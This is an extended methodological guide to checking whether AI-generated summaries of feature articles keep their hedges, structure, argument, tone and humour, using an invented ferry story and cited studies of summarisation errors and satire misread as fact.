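| Wording in the summary | What the passage contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pell "ended her 31-year service" | She announced that the engine was dead | Unsupported: nobody has decided to close the service |
| "vital" repairs | An inspector's order to replace the engine, which later failed | Implied |
| "second marriage" | No such words | Invented quotation |
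| "hid" | She "appears to have told none of her passengers" | Added motive |
| "beloved" | Nothing about how the islanders felt | Added judgement |
| "lifeline" | Eleven people waiting with their shopping | Borderline |

The passage supports "vital" without using the word, because the boat stopped when its engine died. A tester who rejects every adjective that isn't in the article will end up demanding an extractive summary. "Lifeline" is harder to judge because, although people evidently used the ferry for their shopping, the passage doesn't show whether they had another way across.

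All the earlier checks would miss the mistake in the first row. It involves no hedge, opinion or joke, so it wasn't on the item list, and it sounds like a plain report of what happened.

For each summary, the tester records the number of additions of each kind and the total number of claims. The tester shouldn't combine the counts into a single score, because one invented quotation attributed to a real person is worse than half a dozen added adjectives.

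## Checking structure: are the order, weight and argument still there?

A summary can pass every check so far and still mislead if it keeps the article's points but loses the connections between them. Each sentence may be accurate, properly hedged and credited to the right person, while together they suggest a conclusion the article rejects.

### How one sentence depends on another

The linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out a way to describe these connections in *Rhetorical Structure Theory* (1988). They divided a text into short spans, roughly clauses, and named the relations between them. Related spans combine into larger ones, which have relations of their own, so the whole text forms a tree. *Disco-RAG* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, uses the usual terms for the two sides of a relation, "nucleus" for the central span and "satellite" for the span supporting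 it.

In an evidence relation, the satellite gives readers a reason to believe the nucleus. *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) defines a concession as a relation in which the writer admits something that would normally count against the nucleus, but emphasizes the nucleus. In a contrast, however, the two sides usually have equal weight.

Here is an invented paragraph from an essay about the ferry island.

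> A bridge would end the winter cancellations. But it would also fill the village with cars. On Skarra, the next island along, traffic tripled within two years of the bridge opening. The council should buy a new ferry instead.

In the diagram, each indented span depends on the one above it.

```
The council should buy a new ferry   (main claim)
└── reason: A bridge would fill the village with cars
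    ├── concession: A bridge would end the winter cancellations
    └── evidence: Traffic tripled on Skarra after its bridge opened
```

A chatbot might summarise the paragraph as a list:

- A bridge would end winter cancellations.
- It would bring more cars to the village.
- Traffic tripled on Skarra after its bridge opened.
- The council should buy a new ferry.

Every bullet is accurate, but the list omits the words "but" and "instead", as well as the diagram. The concession now comes first, where readers of news expect the main claim, so someone who skims the list could easily think that the essay supports the bridge. A more careful reader might take it for a neutral list of pros and cons, which turns the concession into a contrast. In Peart's tests, bullet points turned a council's aspirations into commitments, and they can distort an argument in a similar way.

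Writers often leave out the joining words, so readers have to infer the relation between clauses. Sediqin and Argamon (2026), in *RAG-RST*, point out that the same two clauses can be related in different ways depending on the writer's purpose. When they asked a strong language model to label pairs of clauses, it scored 0.79 out of 1 for identifying the central clause and 0.74 for naming the relation. Showing it similar labelled examples raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.79. Models can therefore often recover these relations when asked, but they may not keep them when they summarise.

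### Structure in a long feature

A feature article can devote a thousand words to a single concession, and a summary has to reduce it to a phrase without changing its role in the argument.

Some feature writers open with a deliberately misleading scene. The ferry passage begins with islanders stranded on a slipway with their shopping, and for several sentences the council looks responsible. The writer wants readers to make the same mistake she made. If the summary presents the scene's apparent lesson as her finding, it attributes to her a view she went on to reject.

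A late reversal is usually short compared with what it overturns. The ledger in the profile of the clinics' founder may take up two paragraphs out of sixty. A summary that covers each part in proportion to its length would give four sentences to the founder's version of events and half a sentence to the ledger. The reversal would be included, but readers could easily mistake it for a minor detail.

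Essayists often state the other side's case in order to answer it, and good ones state it well. Suppose an essayist who favours closing small hospitals writes 800 words on the best reasons for keeping them open, much of it in her own voice, with sentences like "A local ward saves lives on icy nights." A summary might report this as her position when it is an objection she means to answer. The attribution check won't necessarily catch that mistake, because she did write the sentence and may even believe it.

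Many features end by returning to the opening scene. The founder's profile might close in the same empty waiting room, now that readers know why it is empty. Summaries tend to drop this return because it adds no new fact. Leaving it out is usually acceptable, unless only the last scene shows what the writer concluded.

### A missing number that reversed the impression

In one case from the broadcasters' study of AI answers to news questions, a few missing words reversed the meaning of a statistic. The Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of "219 analyzed extreme weather events in 2024". That is 11%, so a reader could reasonably conclude that climate change has little to do with most extreme weather.

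The answer's source reported that World Weather Attribution, a research group, had recorded 219 weather disasters but had enough information to study only 29 of them in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. The answer gave the 219 and the 25 correctly but left out the 29, so readers couldn't tell that the 25 were out of the 29 disasters studied rather than all 219.

The EBU presents this as missing context, but "analyzed" is also wrong, since the researchers hadn't analysed 219 events. A fact-checker who looked only at the numbers would probably still pass the sentence. The 86% may not hold for all 219 events either, because the 29 disasters studied may not be typical of the other 190. A faithful summary would include all three numbers, or report only that climate change had intensified 25 of the 29 disasters the group studied.

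Journalists found significant problems with context in 14% of the answers in the study. The figure was 23% for Copilot and around 10% for each of the other three assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot did worst because its answers were the shortest. That is plausible, since explaining how three numbers fit together takes a clause or a sentence, while restoring a lost attribution often takes only two words.

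### How much of an argument survives

The most direct measurements of lost arguments come from legal and scientific texts. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) used 1,049 Canadian legal opinions averaging about 4,400 words and 40 computer graphics papers averaging about 6,500. Annotators had already marked the sentences that contained the arguments. In the legal opinions, these sentences stated the issues before the court, the judge's reasons and the conclusions.

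Eight small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families summarised each text. The prompt asked for a summary of a given length and didn't mention arguments. Elaraby and Litman then used GPT-4o to split each essential argument into single facts, and a model judge decided whether each fact was in the summary, missing or wrong. If R is the set of essential arguments, the score for a summary is

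coverage = (1/|R|) × Σ (facts of argument r that the summary gives correctly ÷ all facts in r), summed over every r in R.

Suppose an opinion has two essential arguments, with four facts in the first and two in the second. A summary that includes three facts from the first and none from the second scores (0.75 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.375.

On the full set of legal opinions, the models scored between 0.54 and 0.73, compared with 0.98 for the human summaries. The test appears to have counted the arguments in the human summaries as essential, which would inflate the human score. On the scientific papers, the best model scored about 0.80, close to the human summaries, which scored 0.81 to 0.84 depending on the judge.

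The summaries omitted facts far more often than they misstated them. In the legal summaries, 28% to 47% of the essential facts were missing and only 3% to 6% were wrong.

The models also covered conclusions better than issues or reasons. This remained true when Elaraby and Litman compared arguments of similar length, and when they looked only at cases with nearly all the arguments near the beginning or the end. If a summary of a reporter's investigation had the same bias, it would state her conclusions but few of her reasons, and readers would have little basis for judging how strong her argument was.

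The models tested had 1 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the ones behind the main chatbots. Larger models in the test generally did better, so the figures for current products are probably higher. The difference between the two kinds of text may persist as models improve. Arguments made up less than 8% of the text in the legal opinions, so the models had to find them among procedure and background. Many feature articles are similar, with a few sentences of argument scattered through scenes and biography.

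### Do models neglect the middle?

Older language models used information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. Elaraby and Litman traced summaries back to sentences in the source and found this U-shaped pattern in all eight models, but not in the human summaries of the legal opinions. The models also tended to cover less of the important arguments when the average position of those arguments was later in the source, though the correlations were weak, at roughly −0.1 to −0.4.

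Newer models have much less trouble finding information. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents and a question that only one of them answered, and moved that document between five positions. For English questions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Earlier research had found a drop of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. In most models, accuracy still followed a weak U-shape across positions, but the curve flattened further in the DeepSeek models when they reasoned at length before answering.

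This is more reassuring for people who ask a chatbot specific questions about a long article than for those who want a summary, because a question specifies what the model should look for. Someone who asks what the ferry's log contained will probably get the right answer, but a model asked only for a summary has to identify the log as more important than the shopping.

In one small test that did involve summaries, *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used 40 sets of three US news articles on abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders. The overviews were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Position explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity, and two other measures showed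 no reliable effect. Similarity scores don't measure whether a reader would notice the difference.

The bias varies with the model, the length of the text and the task, as *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Some models favour the beginning and others the end. A tester can easily check for it by noting where each item on the list occurs in the article, then seeing whether the items missing from the summary cluster in one part of the article.

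### Disagreement that turns into consensus

A summary can also lose the disagreement between people quoted in an article. Radio journalists in the Czech Republic had produced an article based on a debate between two speakers. When asked a question about Chinese exports, Copilot used the article but gave only one speaker's view.

Blending the two views is harder to notice because the result sounds balanced. In the ferry feature, Pell blames the council and Arkwright blames Pell. A summary might read "islanders blame a mixture of funding cuts and neglect". Nobody in the article holds this view, and the reader can't tell that Pell and Arkwright disagree.

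Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, using film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. For about 40% of the films, critics gave directly opposing verdicts on at least one aspect, such as the script or the pacing. Models wrote a single summary of each film's reviews, and GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they showed the disagreements.

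When the models combined the reviews themselves, GPT-5 scored 6.7 and two Qwen models did about as well. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.3 and Llama 3.2 3B only 1.2. The same Qwen models scored below 3 when they first answered a series of questions about the reviews and then summarised their own answers. The researchers also read the summaries of 50 films and found that the Llama models often flattened the disagreement or left out the disputed aspects.

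Aghaebe and colleagues then tried working out the overall verdicts before writing any summary. A large model recorded each critic's verdict on each aspect, and a formula found the combination of verdicts that differed least from those of the individual critics. The summarising model only had to put the result into words. This raised the two Llama models' scores to 6.8 and 6.4 but lowered GPT-5's to 5.1. Collecting the opinions in a separate step seems to help weak models, but a strong one may do better working from the reviews themselves.

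Film critics write separate reviews of equal standing, but a feature has one writer, who arranges the sources' accounts and often indicates which one she believes. A summary that gave every account equal weight could therefore be unfaithful too. The ferry summary should show that Pell and Arkwright disagree and that the log supports neither Pell's accusation nor the writer's first impression.

### Losing the link that makes a story make sense

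The Digital Orientalist's *Loss by Omission* reports a test of AI summaries of narrative. In November 2025 Edward Ross asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft's M365 Copilot to summarise the first book of the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text in which a Greek king, Milinda, debates a monk called Nagasena. The first book tells the story that leads up to the debates.

ChatGPT left out the past-life connection between the king and the monk. Ross objects to the omission because karmic links like this are a recurring pattern in Buddhist texts. Without this link, the summary includes their meeting but not the reason the text gives for it.

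All three summaries also omitted a female follower, the only woman who takes an active part in the narrative. Ross accepts that she isn't a central character, so a short summary could fairly leave her out. Ross then gave Copilot its own summary and asked it to list everything important it had missed. Copilot correctly replied that almost all of the story was missing, but it overlooked the woman again. Asking a model what it left out can reveal some omissions, but a human reader still has to list what is missing.

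Ross ran each prompt once and supplied a web link instead of the text, so the test can't show how often such omissions happen.

### Do models shorten instead of summarising?

In 2024 Gerben Wierda, a Dutch IT architect, argued that ChatGPT shortens texts but doesn't summarise them, because summarising requires understanding what matters in a text and shortening doesn't. The models have changed a great deal since then, and later research supports only part of the claim.

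In Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison of human and machine summaries, the models followed the order of the source more closely than people did, and compressed it less, in all five collections. Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's between 66% and 90% of the time, and gave human summaries higher marks for informativeness. *Not too long do read* also found that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, followed the order of scientific abstracts more closely than people did.

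A summary can follow an article's order and still lose its structure. The flawed ferry summary covers the cut, the accusation, Arkwright and the inspector in almost exactly the same order as the passage, but it loses the argument because it never shows that the last of these undermines the first.

Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026), in *The Sum of All Summaries*, tested more directly whether models can identify the important parts of a text. They used 32 English texts of 16 kinds, including essays, interviews and news stories, each with five human summaries. They counted a clause as important if at least one summary used it. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off, then picked out the most important clauses without seeing the summaries. The models scored 0.26 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

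These scores are low mainly because GPT picked too few clauses. About 74% of the clauses it picked were important by this standard, but it found only 16% of all the important ones. Giving GPT one worked example raised the scores to 0.50 and 0.52. Human annotators scored 0.70, but they could see the summaries, which made their task easier. The texts averaged only about 1,000 words.

The legal results count against the strong form of Wierda's claim. If a model shrank every part of an opinion equally, arguments that took up 8% of the original would get about 8% of the summary, or some 20 words, which is too few to hold 73% of the essential facts. Even small models must therefore have been selecting the arguments, though less well than people did. It is fairer to say that models summarise, but stay closer to the surface of the text than a good human writer would.

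Telling a model about an article's structure might help. *StrucSum* (Yuan, Hong and Zhang, 2025) listed beside each sentence of a scientific paper the other sentences most similar to it. With GPT-4o mini, this raised an automatic score for factual consistency from 38 to 58 out of 100, but a broader quality rating rose only from 4.08 to 4.23. The summaries were made of sentences taken from the paper, and the links showed only that two sentences were similar, not that one conceded or proved something. Nobody appears to have tested whether labelling relations such as concession and proof helps a current chatbot summarise a feature article.

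### Writing the argument in five linked steps

Before reading any summary, the tester writes the article's argument in five sentences, one for each step. Every sentence after the first must show which earlier step it relates to and how, using a word such as "because", "although", "but" or "so". If the article has no argument, the steps can follow how the writer's understanding changes. Five steps is a compromise that leaves about 40 words for each in a 200-word summary.

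Choosing the joining words is the hard part because the writer may not have supplied them. As with the item list, two people should ideally work separately and then compare results. If they still disagree about a link, the tester should accept either version in the summary.

The tester then looks for each point in the summary and, separately, for each link. The table does this for the flawed ferry summary.

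| Step in the article | Link to an earlier step | In the flawed summary | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ferry stopped because its engine died | None | No mention that the engine failed | Point missing |
| 2. The council had halved the subsidy in 2019 | May help explain step 1 | The cut "delayed vital repairs" | Link changed |
| 3. Arkwright says Pell had stopped caring about the boat | Competes with step 2 | Present, but with no sign that it is a rival explanation | Link lost |
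| 4. In 2017 an inspector had told Pell to replace the engine | Weakens step 2, because it came before the cut | Present, but with no sign that it weakens anything | Link lost |
| 5. Pell appears to have told none of her passengers | Adds to her responsibility in step 4 | "a warning she hid from her passengers" | Link kept, but overstated |

The summary keeps four of the five points, so it would do fairly well on a check of points alone, but it keeps only one link. A careful reader could work out the fourth link from the dates, since 2019 is in the first sentence and 2017 in the last, but a summary shouldn't depend on that.

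A single 31-word sentence can restore the most important of the missing links: "The writer first blamed the council, which had halved the ferry's subsidy in 2019, but the log shows that an inspector had told Pell to replace the engine two years earlier." This gives away the reversal, which is acceptable in a summary as long as readers can see the view it overturned.

The steps don't have to appear in the article's order. A summary could begin with the inspector, then explain why the islanders blamed the council, and still keep every link between the steps. But if it moves the writer's early suspicion to the end, readers will probably mistake that suspicion for her conclusion.

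To check the weight of each part, the tester marks the most important step and counts the words the summary gives it. A low count isn't a fault by itself, because a reversal can be brief and still clear. A better test is to ask someone who has read only the summary what the writer concluded. If that person names the council, the summary has failed, even if it contains all five points.

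## Checking tone, voice and humour

A summary may give the writer's conclusion without showing that she was furious or joking. Tone is the writer's attitude to the subject, such as anger, affection or doubt. Voice is the habits that make a writer recognisable, such as slang or very short sentences. Humour overlaps with both, but it needs its own check because a summary that takes a joke literally can report the opposite of what the writer meant.

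### When a neutral summary misleads

Suppose an angry essay about the ferry island includes this sentence: "For eleven years the council has paid consultants to find out whether islanders need food, and the answer is still in draft." A summary might read, "The essay examines the council's eleven-year review of ferry services." The facts are right, but the accusation that the council holds the islanders in contempt is missing. Anyone who read only the summary would expect a balanced account of a review.

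This omission is misleading because the accusation is the essay's main claim. If the summary had included "The writer condemns the council's eleven-year delay", readers would miss the insult and some of the anger but still know where she stands. Tone usually matters less in an investigation, because the findings don't depend on the reporter's mood.

Some readers reasonably want the facts without the anger. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) warn in *News is More than a Collection of Facts* that keeping a journalist's moral language can also reinforce stereotypes or polarise readers. They suggest offering a neutral summary beside one that keeps the framing. A calm summary can also be faithful if it makes the writer's attitude clear, which may take only one word, as in "In an angry essay".

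### What rewriting does to a voice

The most detailed recent measurements of voice come from van Nuenen's *Voice Under Revision* (April 2026), which tested rewriting rather than summarising. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories, once with each of three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. One prompt asked only for a rewrite, another for an improved story with the same meaning, and the third for an improved story that kept "the author's voice and emotional tone".

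Van Nuenen compared AI rewrites of stories with the originals on 13 markers of style. Each marker moved in the same direction in all three models, whether the prompt asked for an improvement or just a rewrite. With the "improve" prompt, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while a measure of vocabulary variety rose by 53%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one story about a break-up, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying".

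The study measured the size of each change with Cohen's d:

d = (average after rewriting − average before) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation describes how much the values vary, and a d above 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The average d, ignoring whether the markers rose or fell, was 1.11 with the "improve" prompt and 0.76 with the voice-preserving prompt, which is 32% lower. These averages are rough because the d values for three of the markers are based on a different kind of standard deviation from the other ten.

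Asking the models to keep the author's voice did more to limit what they added than what they removed. It cut the increase in word length by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. GPT and Claude overcorrected on contractions, using slightly more than the original writers.

Asking Claude to preserve the voice could also backfire. One narrator described becoming worried about a stranger online who had changed their name to "disgusting trash". Claude wrote "Something inside me shifted" and added a happiness that "settles over you softly". Neither phrase was in the original. In a summary of a feature, readers might well take such additions for examples of the writer's style.

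The percentages don't apply to summaries, which are usually in the third person and much shorter than the article. Van Nuenen also didn't test whether readers notice the changes. Most readers don't expect a 200-word summary to sound like the writer, so losing the voice is usually acceptable.

Profiles are an exception when the way a person talks is part of the portrait. In one of the oral histories, a health insurance executive talked about what costs are "gonna be" next year. Gemini's rewrite removed that phrasing and gave the executive a line about a "highly specialized and unique skill set". Someone who read only the rewrite would imagine a stiffer person. A short, accurate quotation usually preserves a person's voice better than an imitation does.

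### Angry testimony in neutral words

In May 2026 the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen published a small experiment by Frankowska-Takhari, an accessibility specialist at Springer Nature. She pasted passages from two studies of disabled academics into Microsoft Copilot and asked it to summarise the key themes. The academics had talked about being "kicked out", left "on your own" or in "excruciating" health. Copilot's summary used phrases such as "lack of support", "emotional toll" and "administrative barriers".

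Frankowska-Takhari calls this "moral compression" and considers the summary factually correct. That seems too generous for at least one of her examples. A participant said, "I was kicked out of my doctoral program", and linked this to a diagnosis of schizophrenia. In the summary, participants "reported experiences of identity disruption and emotional strain", which loses a fact, the expulsion, as well as the anger. Another participant's complaint that academia presumes people can work 60 hours a week became "cultural norms of overwork and inflexibility", which is milder but a fair paraphrase.

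The prompt may have caused some of the softening, since a theme covering several people's experiences has to be fairly general. The experiment also used only one tool and had no human summary for comparison. But if an investigation quotes a dozen former patients of the same clinic, a short summary may merge their accounts in a similar way.

Abstract nouns such as "barriers", "challenges" and "strain" are a warning sign. When one appears in the summary, the tester can look up the passage it came from and note who did what to whom. If the article says a clinic turned a woman away and the summary mentions "difficulties with access", the summary doesn't make clear that the clinic did anything.

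### Prompts that keep charged words

Liscio and colleagues tested whether better prompts could help AI summaries keep a journalist's moral framing, meaning language that presents actions as right or wrong. They used 400 news articles, averaging about 25 sentences each, in which people had already marked the morally charged words. Three older open models summarised the articles in up to 200 words.

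The simplest of five prompts asked only for a summary, and another asked the model to preserve the author's moral framing. The other three also asked it to keep as many charged words as possible from a list. The list came from the model itself in one prompt, a small model trained for the task in another, and the human annotators in the third.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 70B on 60 test articles, which averaged about 19 different charged words and 4.3 quoted passages each. Eight media researchers scored the summaries of 24 of these articles on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the moral framing.

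| Prompt | Charged words kept | Quoted passages in summary | Researchers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 5.9 | 1.2 | 2.83 |
| Preserve the moral framing | 6.5 | 1.3 | 3.46 |
| Keep charged words listed by the model | 7.3 | 4.0 | 3.67 |
| Keep charged words found by a trained classifier | 8.8 | 3.4 | 3.96 |
| Keep charged words marked by people | 10.0 | 3.3 | 3.71 |

The plain prompt scored significantly lower than the other four, but the differences among those four could be due to chance. So even a short request to preserve the framing seems to help.

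The number of quoted passages is less impressive than it looks, because some weren't real quotations. In one article, protesters called it "very regrettable" that the United States had taken "a negative stand" on climate change. In the summary, they called the American plan a "regrettable" and "negative" stand, which turned single words from one sentence into two separate quotations.

The researchers also explained their scores whenever they rated two summaries differently. Lost moral framing was the subject of 58% of their comments on the plain summaries. One researcher objected that a summary had dropped the article's speculative tone and presented everything as fact, so a summary that loses an article's tone can also lose its hedges.

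But the more elaborate prompts sometimes made a model add framing to neutral passages. This complaint appeared in 14% of the comments when the prompt simply asked for the moral framing and 23% when the model had made its own list of charged words, compared with about 2% with the trained classifier and 3% with the plain prompt. One summary called a revelation "a blow for the Trump campaign", which the article never said. Anyone who asks a chatbot to keep the writer's tone should check the summary for added framing, especially if the chatbot chose the words to keep.

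Counting charged words isn't a good way to check a summary's tone. In a separate part of the study, 62 people highlighted passages they thought were morally framed and rated how well each summary preserved them. Their ratings didn't correlate significantly with the number of charged words the summary kept. A summary can repeat "disgraceful" but apply it to the wrong person, or drop every charged word and still make clear that the writer condemns the council.

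### Why jokes don't survive shortening

A joke often depends on its exact wording and on what readers learn last, and a summary changes both. An ironic writer doesn't mean the words literally, so a model that paraphrases them literally will get the meaning wrong.

West and Horvitz (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted despite Making Serious Advances"*, studied how small a change can remove a joke. They built an online game in which players edited headlines from The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, to make them pass as real news. Players earned more points for changing fewer words, and other players rated how serious the results looked.

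One player changed "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" to "Bob Dylan diagnosed with bipolar disorder". The original is funny because it treats God's mysterious ways as a medical symptom. The version with Dylan's name could pass as a real news headline.

A third of the 2,801 edited headlines differed from the original by one word, and 57% by no more than two. Of the edited headlines with at least two ratings, 36% looked serious to most raters, 32% still looked satirical to most, and the rest split them evenly. West and Horvitz found that 89% of the successful single-phrase edits replaced a noun phrase, and that players replaced the last phrase of the headline especially often. The researchers call such endings "micro-punchlines".

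The game rewarded players for finding the weakest point of a joke, so its results don't show how often an ordinary summary would destroy one, but they do suggest where to look. In 2022 The Needling, a satirical site in Seattle, ran a story in which geologists promised that Mount Rainier would not erupt during the reader's lifetime, "with Possible Exception of Very End". Without the last six words, that is a reassuring forecast. GeekWire reported in 2024 that Google's AI Overviews were using the story to answer searches about an eruption.

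### A joke left out, explained or taken literally

In the ferry feature, the writer jokes that the most informative word in the council's statement was "Regards". Leaving the joke out of a summary is usually fine.

The summary could also explain the joke, such as by saying "The writer mocks the council's long and empty reply". This loses the humour but is faithful, and readers still learn what she thinks of the council. The explanation has to be right, though. "The writer was amused by the council's politeness" shows that there is a joke but gets its meaning wrong.

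The joke became a literal statement in the flawed summary: the council had "sent its regards". Testers most need to catch this outcome because it turns a complaint about an evasive reply into a friendly gesture.

A summary of a humorous column can mislead just by leaving out the jokes. Suppose a columnist argues, with careful costings, that the council should replace the ferry with a catapult. A summary that keeps the costings but drops the absurd details could make this sound like a serious proposal. Adding "jokingly" would fix most of the problem, but a better summary would also mention that the column's real target is the council's habit of choosing the cheapest bid.

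A summary can also contain jokes that aren't in the article. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes the American news site's experiment with using AI for 150-word summaries of news stories. In a summary meant to represent someone else's article, even a good joke is an unsupported addition if the article's writer didn't make it.

### Satire in AI answers

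The clearest cases of jokes reported as fact come from chatbots and search engines that chose their own sources. In June 2025, during the broadcasters' study of AI assistants, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini replied that he "allegedly" had, citing a satirical Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts".

Gemini didn't mention that the segment was comedy. It repeated a lewd pun about Musk's right arm as though it were news. It also quoted a line that the gesture was "very explicit" and not a "Nazi hello", but added the words "no, no". The denial was apparently sarcastic, so readers who took it literally would understand the opposite of what was meant. The accompanying link led to a video from The Telegraph that contained none of this information. Radio France's evaluator complained that Gemini had spread false information in the broadcaster's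 name.

The EBU found similar mistakes by Perplexity. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity used a satirical column about the shame of arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla, and presented it as a plain observation about French society. In an answer for the Dutch broadcasters, it linked to De Speld as a source on Musk's gesture without mentioning that the site is satirical.

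Google's AI Overviews had become notorious for this a year earlier, in May 2024, when they repeated The Onion's advice to eat rocks, one of the examples in The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*. Google told Fortune (2024) that such examples came from "generally very uncommon queries" and didn't represent most people's experience. That may be true, since people share the funniest failures and don't keep track of the ordinary answers.

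As late as April 2025, an AI Overview presented an old April Fool's story as true, as Silicon UK reported in *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True*. The story, which had also fooled human journalists, claimed that the Welsh town of Cwmbran had the most roundabouts per square kilometre. Its writer, Ben Black, then changed the article to make the joke clear, which suggests that it hadn't been obvious before.

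In June 2025, Google and Meta's AI both reported that Cape Breton Island in Canada had its own time zone. According to Daily Hive, they were citing an article by Janel Comeau in The Beaverton, a Canadian satirical publication. The invented zone was 12 minutes ahead of the rest of Nova Scotia. The claim also reached a mailing list about time zone data, where Olson (2025), in *Cape Breton Island "time zone"*, advised members to be alert on the following 1 April.

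People miss satire too. In the headline game, 8% of the unedited Onion headlines seemed like real news to most raters, and 10% of the real headlines seemed like satire.

None of these cases involved summarising a single article on request. A search engine may mix one sentence from a satirical page with serious sources, while a model that has the whole article has far more clues to its tone. Some clues may still be missing, for example if a magazine puts the word "Humour" above the headline and the reader pastes in only the text below it.

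### How well current models understand satire

The most recent test is more encouraging, at least for large models. For *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026), Gupta, Liu and Joshi collected 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. They asked models to identify the real event, person or habit behind each article and to explain the satire. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

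Four small open models averaged only about 1.7 to 2.3 for identifying the target. Roughly half of their answers got the lowest score, often because they treated invented characters and events as real. One answer credited a woman invented for a Betoota article with an Instagram following and a career in recruitment. Another believed a mock report that Canada was a struggling outsider at the Winter Olympics, and its fluent explanation missed the joke.

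GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same questions about 100 Betoota articles. They averaged 4.1 to 4.5 for the target and at least 4.9 for the explanation, so the 2024 failures are a poor guide to what today's best models can understand.

But these scores have limits. Human annotators checked only 50 of the judge's ratings, all for answers by one of the small models, and agreed poorly with one another about the quality of the explanations. More importantly for summaries, the prompts told the models that the articles were satirical. A model that can explain a joke when someone points it out may still miss it when asked only to "Summarise this article".

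A satirical article is absurd throughout, but a serious feature of five thousand words may contain only one ironic adjective. For example, a reader can tell that a founder's "famous modesty" is ironic only because the writer has just counted his portraits. There seems to be no published test of whether current models notice this kind of irony in long articles, so testers have to check for themselves.

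Gupta and colleagues also found that the small models gave better explanations when the prompt split the task into steps, including identifying what the article presents on the surface, what the writer actually believes, and how the gap between the two creates the satire. The tester can use the same steps in the item list, for example by writing "surface: he is modest; meaning: he is vain; clue: the portraits" beside "famous modesty". The mistake is then easy to spot if the summary describes the founder as modest.

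### Comparing two readers' impressions

The person who made the item list knows the article too well to judge how a summary sounds to someone who hasn't read it. A better check is to give the article to one person and the summary to another, and ask both to describe the writer's attitude.

Each reader answers the same questions in their own words:

- What does the writer think of the main people and organisations?
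- How strongly does the writer feel about this?
- Did the writer mean everything literally?

The last question should stay last, because it may make people look for jokes they hadn't noticed. After answering, the readers underline the words that gave them each impression. The tester then compares the answers, as in this table of invented examples.

| Piece | Reader of the article | Reader of the summary | Result |
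|---|---|---|---|
| Angry essay | She is furious with the council | She strongly disapproves of the council | Softened, usually acceptable |
| Angry essay | She is furious with the council | She is explaining how the council reviewed the ferry | Attitude lost |
| Founder's profile | She finds his modesty ridiculous | She admires his modesty | Irony taken literally |
| Catapult column | He is making fun of the council's penny-pinching | He wants the council to build a catapult | Joke taken literally |
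| Ferry feature | She is wry, and uneasy about having blamed the council | She is outraged on the islanders' behalf | Attitude changed |

The flawed ferry summary, with its "revenge" and "beloved lifeline", would probably produce the last row. A summary can add anger to a restrained article as well as remove it from an angry one.

Readers of the same article may disagree about its tone, so it's worth asking at least two. If one finds the writer affectionate towards Pell and the other finds her cold, the tester should accept either impression from the summary's reader. But if both can tell that the writer is joking and the summary's reader can't, the summary has failed to convey the humour.

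Each person should read only one version of a given article, because the first would influence how they judge a second. With four articles and six summaries of each, six readers can cover all 24 summaries if each reads one summary of every article.

The tester also marks each joke on the item list as omitted, explained, kept or taken literally. The two checks can give different results. A summary might omit all four jokes in a profile and still convey the writer's attitude correctly. It might also keep three jokes but take the fourth literally, when that joke is the one that shows what she thinks of the founder.

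## Scoring a set of summaries: human readers, automatic metrics and model judges

Four articles with five summaries each give the tester 20 summaries to check for hedges, attribution, additions, structure and tone. Software can do some of this work. Two summary sentences about the ferry show what the main kinds of software catch and miss. "The cut delayed repairs" drops the hedge in the article's "may have delayed repairs". "The cut was revenge" leaves out that this is only Pell's belief.

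### Counting words shared with a reference

The oldest method compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE, a measure from 2004, counts the words they share. In its simplest form, precision P is the share of the summary's words that are also in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that are also in the summary. The score combines them:

F = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

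The table scores some possible wordings against a faithful reference.

| Reference | Summary | P | R | F | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cut may have delayed repairs | The cut possibly delayed repairs | 4/5 | 4/6 | 0.73 | Yes |
| The cut may have delayed repairs | The cut delayed repairs | 4/4 | 4/6 | 0.80 | No |
| Pell believes the cut was revenge | Pell calls the cut revenge | 4/5 | 4/6 | 0.73 | Yes |
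| Pell believes the cut was revenge | The cut was revenge | 4/4 | 4/6 | 0.80 | No |
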